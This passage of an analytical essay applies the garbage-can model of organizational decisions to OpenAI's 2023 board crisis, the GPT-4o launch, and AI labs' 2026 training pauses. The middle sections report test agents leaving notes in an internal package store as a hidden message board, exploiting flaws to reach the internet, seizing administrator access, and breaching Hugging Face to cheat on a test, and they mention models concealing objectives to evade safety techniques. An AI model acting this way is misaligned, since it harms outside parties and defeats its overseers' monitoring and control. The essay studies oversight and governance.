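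Additional problems make a choice harder to complete in the 1972 simulation, but at OpenAI they made the decision easier. A director might have forgiven one surprise launch, but after the talks about Toner they could see it as part of a pattern. The simulation cannot represent this because its problems have no content and do not affect how anyone interprets other problems.

Sutskever and the three independent directors talked separately instead of waiting for a scheduled board meeting, which Altman and Brockman would have attended. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and sent it only to them, in a disappearing email. He testified that Altman would have found a way to end the discussions if he had learned of them. The people who raised the problem thus created a choice opportunity for it and controlled who could attend. MacLellan reports that Brockman, the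 chair, was not on the video call in which the others dismissed Altman, and that Microsoft and the other large investors knew nothing beforehand.

Secrecy kept out people who could have checked the evidence. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever testified that it had not occurred to him to speak to the other people it named. One entry concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Murati had told Sutskever that Altman falsely claimed the legal department had said the model could skip the joint safety board. Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had skipped it, and said that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. Talking to the company's lawyers might have strengthened or weakened that part of the case.

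OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's published summary, the directors acted within their authority but on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

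This last finding limits what the case can show about a pause, because the directors were not responding to test results from a dangerous model. Still, Toner has said that Altman often gave them inaccurate information about safety procedures, so they could not tell how well those procedures worked. Zilis testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

### The reversal

After the directors announced the dismissal on November 17, people without a vote became participants. Brockman resigned in protest. Fortune (2023) reports that Murati became interim chief executive and moved to rehire Altman. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking the board to resign, and OpenAI's executives had given the directors a 30-minute ultimatum. Sutskever, who testified that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, signed the petition for Altman's return.

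Murati might have made a difference if the directors had included her earlier. According to Mowshowitz, they counted on her support but did not tell her why they had dismissed Altman, even though much of their evidence came from her. Robertson and colleagues report her testimony that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. If she had known the reasons for the dismissal, she could at least have explained them to the staff as interim chief executive.

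Over the weekend of the crisis, the directors also discussed a new solution, a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he did not know which side proposed it first, that he opposed it, and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

On November 21 the board agreed to bring Altman and Brockman back. Toner and McCauley left the board, Sutskever lost his seat, and D'Angelo stayed. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, three governance lawyers warn that a board almost always loses credibility when it reverses itself mainly because of outside pressure. The vacant seats had made the vote to remove Altman possible, but they didn't give the directors any influence over the employees and investors who then opposed it.

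### GPT-4o and the party planned before the tests

In spring 2024 OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. The launch was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the work told The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the date. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. The testers finished in a week, despite complaints from employees, though Fortune (2024) reports that they took nine days.

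OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests called the timing "squeezed" but said that a week had been enough to complete them. The team had anticipated the tight schedule. In April it agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

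The 1972 simulation has no equivalent of a fixed launch date, so a harder problem postpones the decision. OpenAI set the launch date first, and the testers had to fit their work into the time available. They managed this partly by bringing in more people, which the simulation does not allow either. In the model's terms, they seem to have reached a decision by resolution, at least for the dangers they tested for.

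With the fallback plan, a bad result could have changed which version OpenAI launched without moving the date. The plan was a real safeguard, since it would have kept an alarming model from the public. It also settled part of the release decision in April, before the testers had the final model. It would have failed to cover only a danger present in both versions or one discovered after the launch.

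A later date would probably not have changed this result. Employees expected the model to pass, but complained that OpenAI had treated its new safety rules as an afterthought. Accounts of the launch describe no catastrophic danger that another week would have revealed. The date mattered more because it limited what the tests could find. If testers need two weeks to uncover a dangerous ability, a one-week schedule puts the launch before the discovery, and the company decides by oversight even if everyone attends the meetings.

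Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o was not an isolated case. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. The member of the testing team recalled that the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI committed to allowing more time in future.

### Launches that slipped

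The Decoder reported that OpenAI had led many users to expect GPT-4o's new voice feature immediately, but then postponed it to the fall because safety tests were still under way. The launch date set by its leaders therefore did not force OpenAI to release everything planned for that date. Voice was easier to delay than the model because OpenAI could launch the model without it.

In summer 2025 OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone could download and run on their own machines. Altman first moved the release from June to later in the summer, saying that researchers had made an unexpected advance. On July 11, with the launch planned for the following week, he announced a second delay for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model on August 5.

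Altman's announcement did not explain who had asked for the extra tests or at what meeting, so it is unknown whether attendance affected the decision. His reason for the delay, that the company cannot take the weights back once they are public, applies regardless of who attended. OpenAI could add a safeguard to GPT-4o or withdraw it after launch, because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Delaying the open-weight model may also have cost OpenAI less money, since it was giving the model away.

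## What the pauses of 2026 show

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI delayed releases. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their training, and both published accounts of the weeks beforehand. Outsiders can therefore compare the dates of the warnings and the pauses, and ask whether evidence caused each pause or whether a problem, a solution and an occasion to decide happened to coincide.

The table lists the main pauses roughly in the order in which they began. The companies have not published every starting date.

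| Began | Company | What it stopped or limited | Details published |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic | Release of Mythos Preview, except to selected companies | April 7 |
| July 19–25 | OpenAI | Internal use: a cybersecurity test, some research runs, then one research model | July 21 to August 26 |
| After the July breach | OpenAI | Training: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | August 18 |
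| After the July breach | OpenAI | Training: its largest reinforcement-learning run, held until August 28 | August 18 |
| After its own July incidents | Anthropic | Training: higher-risk environments, for several weeks | August 31 |
| August 7 | OpenAI | Training and internal use: work on Astra that lacked new controls | August 7 |
| November | Anthropic | Training: the start of its next model, by at least six weeks | November 30 |
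| By November 30 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | November 30 |

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, the models looked for answers on the internet, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

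By then, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had been working around their restrictions for two months. On May 12 an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Artifactory is an internal store of software packages, and many agents could reach it. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the store became a message board. By May 26 agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow.

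On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. By late on July 4 the agents' traffic had caused an Artifactory outage. Responders then found an unauthorized user account and other signs that the agents had gained administrator-level control. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, blocked some of the routes the agents had used, and rebuilt it. This also wiped the message board, which OpenAI said was only a side effect. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had built a new board and regained internet access.

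The technical report shows that some OpenAI employees had seen the board in May and others in June, while the leaders responsible for the July response did not know it existed. The public had first heard a different version. OpenAI staff described the board at a security conference on August 5, and Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that the company had discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. Fortune later described the board as unknown to OpenAI's employees.

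In the garbage-can model, a latent problem is one that people have recognized but that is attached to no open choice. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed the board in its first two weeks, so it was not yet a problem in the model's terms. From late May, it was a latent problem if the team thought it was dangerous but had no occasion to raise it, but still not a recognized problem if the team took it for a curiosity. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical post on LessWrong, argues that the team decided not to interfere, halt work or tell anyone more senior. OpenAI reports only what the team observed and does not describe any such decision.

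On June 27 staff had to decide whether to stop the run, and they knew about the board when they advised against stopping it, so the problem was not latent. They misjudged it, much as NASA misjudged the foam that struck Columbia. The 1972 simulation has no such misjudgments, because its participants always solve a problem once they have spent enough energy on it.

The decision to resume testing on July 7 fits the garbage-can model best. Some employees knew that agents were passing messages and using Artifactory to move through the network, but the leaders in charge of the response did not, so the company decided to restart without taking this into account. Someone from the June on-call team might have changed that decision by mentioning it. However, the responders already had evidence of an administrator-level compromise, and the company still resumed testing two days after finding it, so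 another alarming fact might not have changed the decision.

Another gap was in monitoring. OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many of its frontier training runs, but not in these tests. It later estimated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had both missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it wrote that they "should have".

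### The halt in July

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to check whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19 OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity in its research systems, where agents were carrying out an attack separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI staff began stopping ExploitGym runs. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its break-in.

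OpenAI then widened the halt. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. By July 23 it had shut down nearly all work involving the family of research models behind the breach, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model responsible.

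OpenAI seems to have been responding to evidence. It acted within about a day of the alert, stopped the most exposed work first and left its customer products running. Nobody had to wait for a scheduled meeting. The response also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much as the work it monitors.

The eight weeks before the alert are harder to fit into that account. *Epoch AI's OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. The breach showed that a model would do so unasked, against a real company, to cheat on a test. But OpenAI had seen a milder form of the same behavior in May, when agents used a software flaw to get onto the internet. By July the harm was greater, and another company had made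 it public.

OpenAI began halting the test before anyone had connected the two events, so the first stop did not depend on Hugging Face's announcement. The announcement may have mattered more for the wider pause. Without it, OpenAI's staff might have treated what happened on July 19 as a second internal break-in, repaired the damage and resumed testing within days, as they had earlier in the month.

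OpenAI has also given different explanations for what followed. *Axios' AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman called the breach the first he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. But the company told reporters when it announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on August 18 that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. It also cited Astra, an unreleased model that might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks.

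The dates support Altman's explanation of how the slowdown began. At the security conference, a member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra later that week, so that conclusion cannot have started the slowdown. It can explain the stricter controls that came afterward, though the concerns behind the slowdown may also have contributed to them. The company's remark to reporters was about safeguards, not the pause.

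In the garbage-can model, the lock would be a solution attached to two problems. Part of OpenAI's solution was monitoring that the company already used elsewhere and then extended. The two problems also overlapped more than its public statements suggested. OpenAI said that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach, but on July 19 another unreleased model from the Astra family found a signing key left by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access to Artifactory.

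### Astra's four weeks

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra. "Critical" is the top level in its safety framework and covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The conclusion followed several days of test results, and OpenAI announced it within a day, along with a pause in any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. The test results apparently created the occasion for a decision.

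The end of the pause is more ambiguous. On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra. It confirmed on September 1, in *OpenAI's Path to Astra (2026)*, that Astra met the critical threshold, and it judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra early that month, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers. Some smaller experimental training runs remained on hold.

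OpenAI had gathered evidence in the meantime. In tests that tried to trick models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The company also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did. These results are good reasons to resume work, although a simulated test cannot show how a model will behave in every real system.

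But OpenAI set the higher standards for the large run while the run was on hold, and then decided for itself that it had met them. Outsiders could not have predicted from its August 18 statement that the run would restart ten days later. They also can't tell how long the release slipped, because OpenAI had not announced a date for it. Axios reports that Toner, the former director, welcomed the pause and argued that pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than imposing a fixed delay. In the same article, Andrew Freedman of Fathom warned that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

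### Anthropic's spring and summer

Anthropic's first limit of the year was on the release of Mythos Preview. On April 7 it announced that only selected technology and cybersecurity companies would get the model, because it was so good at hacking. *Axios' Scoop (2026)* describes this as the first time an AI company had taken such a step with a new model. Mythos had found security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic announced the danger and the restriction together, so there is no sign that a warning had to wait for a meeting. However, OpenAI was preparing a similar limited release, so the remedy was already familiar in the industry.

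In June a US government order forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Statement on the US government directive to suspend access (2026)* records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and barred foreign nationals from using the models. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for all customers. The suspension lasted twenty days, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Like the court order in San Francisco, the directive took the main decision away from the organization, regardless of who attended its meetings that week. The government's letter did not give specific details of its security concern, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence behind it.

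Anthropic gave two different impressions of whether it was pausing, so the order of events later that summer matters. OpenAI disclosed its breach on July 21, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests run by an outside organization. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

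Anthropic then published a risk report on August 14. *Axios' Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2" (2026)* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents, but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Four days later, OpenAI announced its own pause. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

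Anthropic has not published the dates of the training pause. If it began no earlier than July 30, "several weeks" means at least three, and it was over by August 31, then it must have begun by August 10 and lasted until at least August 20. On those assumptions, Anthropic had paused some of its training on the day it published a report saying that no pause was necessary.

The two positions do not strictly conflict, because a company can pause some training to fix a fault and still maintain that it has no need to pause all of it. Anthropic told Axios that it paused training in some environments to give itself time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments, and most of the training resumed once a new monitor was running. The limited scope of the pauses and the way they ended both suggest that Anthropic was responding to a particular fault. When they began depended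 much more on chance, because they followed from OpenAI's disclosure.

The same risk report mentioned "Model 2", which was apparently stronger than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic did not plan to release. This should not be counted as another pause. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, and its staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work. The company also admitted it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

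### A remedy older than the breach

In late July, employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, which 1,386 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei and Pachocki signed the letter, and Nolan reports that both their companies endorsed it within hours.

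Nolan attributes the letter to the summer's incidents. The signatories' own stated reason was that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Their statement does not mention Hugging Face, so the breach may have prompted the letter more than it shaped its argument.

The idea of a pause was much older. Watchdogs had urged the industry to slow down for years, as Ortutay notes. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. It reasoned that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards. On June 4, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.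 Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July letter.

So the remedy was available before the breach, and people with a long-standing interest in it were ready to promote it. In those respects it resembles a solution in the garbage-can model. But Cohen and colleagues had in mind solutions whose owners look for almost any question they might answer. The people behind the letter had named a specific problem, and slowing automated research directly addresses it. Preparing a remedy for a foreseen problem is also ordinary prudence.

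Some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, suggested on X that the pauses might be a success story for the letter, and hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything. OpenAI's first measures fit this account poorly, because the company began stopping tests on July 19, before the public knew about its role in the breach. The letter requested government support for tools to slow the whole field, not pauses by individual companies, which it described as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter might still have made both companies more willing to continue their pauses or to publicize them.

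The word "pacing" spread further than the proposal. OpenAI used it in August for a two-week security measure. Anthropic applied it both to coordination across the field and to any choice within a company that puts safety before speed. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on September 12, and Parekh recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him by that night. By then, anyone could attach the word to a breach, a dangerous new ability, or the prospect of automated research, although the measures it described had little in common.

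Steven Adler's criticism of ad hoc pauses is partly about this difference. He also wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pacing, and told Nolan that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. A lab could publish beforehand what would make it stop and what would allow it to resume, even if it cannot schedule its response to an incident nobody foresaw. In August neither company had given outsiders enough detail to work out when its training would restart.

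### Six weeks in November

Anthropic's last pause of the year differs from the others because, according to Amodei, neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused it. In the passage of his essay that StanislavKrym reproduced, he wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January. According to Ortutay, Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

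Anthropic had evidence to act on in November, even without an incident. It had judged that its existing protections fell short of what the next model would require. Ortutay also reports that METR, the outside evaluator, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that learns it is moving faster has a reason to check its safeguards before an incident occurs. On this reading, the November decision is the clearest case in 2026 of a lab deciding in the ordinary, deliberate way.

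In the garbage-can reading, the start of a large training run is a scheduled occasion for a decision, and existing worries about security can attach to it even if nothing new has happened. By November there was also a well-known remedy, which Amodei had been promoting since September, and many people wanted Anthropic to use it. Nolan describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally. On November 24, six days before the announcement, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

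That report probably did not cause the delay. Anthropic had meant to start pretraining in November, and Amodei's essay, which is more than 4,000 words long and outlines a proposed law, would have taken some time to prepare. The fears themselves could have contributed, because employees presumably held them, and may have expressed them to managers, well before a journalist wrote about them. The report might also have affected when or how prominently Anthropic announced the delay, but outsiders cannot confirm any of these possibilities.

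It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. The first commenter's question is hard to settle because Anthropic had never published its original schedule. Its other measures, such as moving staff from model development to safety work, make a purely cosmetic delay less likely.

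Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that delaying pretraining by that long would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect.

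The group expected a larger effect from another Anthropic measure, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic had adopted this rule only as an experiment, but the group estimated that keeping it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A short wait that applies to every new model may therefore matter more than a longer one-time pause.

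But two or three days is a poor measure of the delay, because its main purpose was to give Anthropic time to protect the files that contain its models and to improve the models' alignment. If Anthropic finishes that work before training starts, the next model will be safer than it would have been, even if it arrives only slightly later. The delay will have achieved very little if Anthropic starts training in January with the work unfinished. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the separate pause in general release was meant to let safety and security work keep up with development.

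### The missing names and meetings

OpenAI's technical report dates many events to the day and sometimes describes what a single agent was trying to do, but it is much vaguer about people. An "internal team" saw the board in May, "on-call response staff" advised against stopping the run in June, and certain "leaders" did not know about the board in July. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart on July 7, or whether anyone who had investigated the June alarm took part. After July 20, teams reported regularly to executive leadership, but the company has not disclosed which executives chose to pause reinforcement learning, whether anyone objected, or why they settled on two weeks.

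The same is true of the decisions to resume. OpenAI gave a date and a general reason for restarting its large run, but did not name the people who judged that the new requirements were met. It came closest to identifying a particular occasion when it said it had reached its conclusion about Astra "last night". The company has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were not entirely clear.

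Anthropic has published less. It says the April reorganization came from its security team, but it has not said who paused the higher-risk training environments in the summer or who decided to resume them. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided on the November delay, which could mean the chief executive, the founders, the board or a larger group. He did not say when the decision was made, what alternatives the company considered, or whether the planned start of training prompted the question of a delay.

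Outside reviewers have not filled these gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period leaves out the team's observation in May, the advice of June 27, the first response in early July and all the pauses after the breach. More documents may emerge from an investigation by Alabama's attorney general, who sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August. Attorneys general in other states have asked the company to preserve internal records.

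## How to separate timing from evidence, competition and leadership

The published accounts of the 2026 pauses fit more than one explanation. A pause that began at an odd moment may have depended on who happened to be at a meeting, but it may also have followed a rival's announcement or a chief executive's change of mind. Cohen and colleagues offered no way to measure how much of an organization's behavior its evidence explains, but this can be measured with ordinary statistical methods.

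### The share that evidence explains

Take one kind of decision, such as whether to stop a training run after a warning, and collect many cases of it. Let "pause" equal 1 if the company stops the run and 0 if it continues. The share of the variation in these decisions that the strength of the evidence explains is

Var(E[pause | evidence]) / Var(pause)

Var is the variance, a measure of how widely values scatter around their average. E[pause | evidence] is the chance of a pause at a given strength of evidence, where E stands for expected value, not energy as in the 1972 program. The ratio is 1 if the evidence settles every decision and 0 if knowing the evidence doesn't help predict the decision.

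Suppose strong and weak warnings are equally likely, and one lab pauses after 90 percent of the strong ones and 10 percent of the weak ones. It pauses after half of all warnings, so Var(pause) is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The chance of a pause is always 0.4 away from its average of 0.5, so the top of the ratio is 0.4², or 0.16. Evidence therefore explains 0.16/0.25, or 64 percent, of the variance in its pauses. A second lab pauses after 55 percent of strong warnings and 45 percent of weak ones. Its chances are only 0.05 from the average, so evidence explains 0.0025/0.25, or 1 percent. Both labs pause equally often, so an outsider could not tell them apart by counting pauses.

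The ratio shows only how much of the variation the evidence leaves unexplained, so it would be a mistake to attribute the second lab's other 99 percent to timing. Suppose that half of its warnings arrive shortly before a planning meeting and half arrive when no meeting is near. Before a meeting, it pauses after every strong warning and 90 percent of weak ones. At other times, it pauses after 10 percent of strong warnings and no weak ones. Overall, it still pauses after 55 percent of strong warnings and 45 percent of weak ones, but the evidence and the calendar together explain 82 percent of the variation, nearly all of it due to the calendar. If the pauses depended instead on whether the main rival had slowed down, or whether the chief executive was worried, the numbers could be exactly the same, but the explanation would be competition or leadership.

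The figure also depends on how common strong warnings are. If only one warning in 20 is strong, the first lab's figure falls from 64 percent to 25 percent, even though the lab responds to each kind of warning as before. Anyone comparing two companies this way should therefore give the chances of a pause along with the ratio.

Evidence can also be wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a warning in the document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The company said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Suppose the first lab's tests misjudge one in five dangerous models and one in five safe ones, and the lab goes by the tests. The test results still explain 64 percent of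 its decisions, but the actual danger explains only 23 percent. Someone who learned years later which models had been dangerous would think the lab looked erratic, even though it had followed its evidence as closely as before.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations lead to different expectations, and each is open to a case that would count against it.

| Explanation | Prediction | A case that would count against it |
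|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Similar findings bring similar responses, whatever the calendar | A lab gets two equally strong warnings and pauses after only one |
| Timing | Similar findings bring different responses, depending on which occasions for deciding are open | Every serious warning leads to an emergency meeting and the same response |
| Competition | Pauses come when rivals also slow down | A lab stops alone while its rivals speed up |
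| Leadership | Outcomes follow the chief executive's view, whoever else attends | A lab pauses although its chief executive opposes it |

The explanations overlap because one event can support several of them. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, and that two things had since changed his mind. One was how fast AI had been improving since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face breach, which he thought every frontier company should treat as its own. If Anthropic's later delay followed from that change of mind, leadership explains it. But evidence had changed the leader's mind, and some of that evidence came from a rival's accident that had also made the rival slow down.

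Anthropic's delay in November is the nearest thing to a test of the competition explanation. About a month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's filing that it would not pace the frontier on its own. It would admit outside evaluators but wanted the other measures to apply across the industry, so a reader of the filing would not have expected it to delay a training run alone. The test is imperfect because Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post believed that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time to safety problems that fall.

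Timing is the easiest explanation to support after the fact, because almost any announcement will fall within a week or two of a share listing, election, product launch or conference. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic confidentially filed a draft of its listing documents on June 1 and called for a global pause mechanism three days later. Another commenter on the November delay noticed that it would end about when the new Congress took its seats. A researcher would have to name the relevant occasions before looking at the dates.

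The calendar can influence an announcement without chance being involved. Critics of the June proposal suspected that Anthropic wanted to look responsible to investors just before its listing. If they were right, the calendar mattered only because somebody chose the date strategically, and the garbage-can model leaves out strategy.

### The case against chance

A skeptic could accept all of this and still doubt that accidents matter much. In their view, competition determines whether a lab can stop without falling too far behind, a few leaders determine whether it wants to, and neither depends on who attends a particular meeting.

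Employees of the labs have made the first half of this argument. The July letter cited the pressure against slowing down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI, a signatory quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop on its own. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by continuing, because it avoids falling behind if the others continue and pulls ahead if they stop. Yet all of the labs might prefer a world in which everyone stopped.

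Some events in 2026 fit this account. Anthropic argued in its June report that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less than a joint one. According to Fudan University's analysis, the company released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days later. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic claims in the October filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI, and that it has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws have accepted the argument too. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they called coordinated pacing "likely" the only mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe.

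However, the labs have an interest in this argument because it excuses each of them from going first. It is also too strong, since both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some training in 2026 without an agreement with their rivals. Competition may limit how long a lab can stop more than whether it stops at all.

The other half of the skeptic's argument concerns control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes who holds the votes under the October filing. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, however many public shares Anthropic sells. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, holds another special share, which its trustees use to elect a majority of the board. The trust's share has no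 end date, but the founders' share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their company for 90 days.

This protects Anthropic's leaders from investors who might object to a costly pause, but it doesn't give any one person control of the company. If most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Other labs concentrate control more. At SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, Elon Musk has rights to about 42 percent of the profits but controls more than 80 percent of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg also holds extra votes at Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. If leadership explains pauses, decisions at SpaceX and Meta should follow one person's opinions more closely than decisions at Anthropic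 do.

Votes also affect model training only indirectly. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that the trust and the founders choose the directors, the directors supervise the managers, and the managers and their staff decide how to build and train the models. According to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The voting rules therefore show who could replace the people in charge, but not who would hear about a worrying test result, or when.

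### A leader's attention is scarce too

Concentrated control could increase the role of chance, because decisions then depend on what a few people notice. Suppose that any of five managers may stop a training run, and that each independently has a 50 percent chance of noticing a strong warning in time. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. If only the chief executive may stop the run, the chance is 50 percent. If strong and weak warnings are equally common and nobody stops a run after a weak one, the strength of the evidence explains 94 percent of the variation in whether runs are stopped under the five managers, and 33 percent under the chief executive alone.

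The example is exaggerated, since managers talk to one another and good staff make sure the chief executive hears the worst news. But a leader can hear of a danger without giving it much thought. Altman's reaction to the Hugging Face breach suggests that leaders respond to how vivid a warning is as well as how strong it is. An ambiguous test result that reaches a chief executive in the week of a share listing may get very little attention.

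The same problem can arise one level up. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that it had two members at the time of the filing, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who also runs the drug company Novartis. One absence would therefore remove half the committee. The trust also had an empty seat. None of this proves that either body has missed anything, and a small committee can meet at short notice more easily than a large one. But rules about who has power don't determine what those people will be thinking about when a warning arrives.

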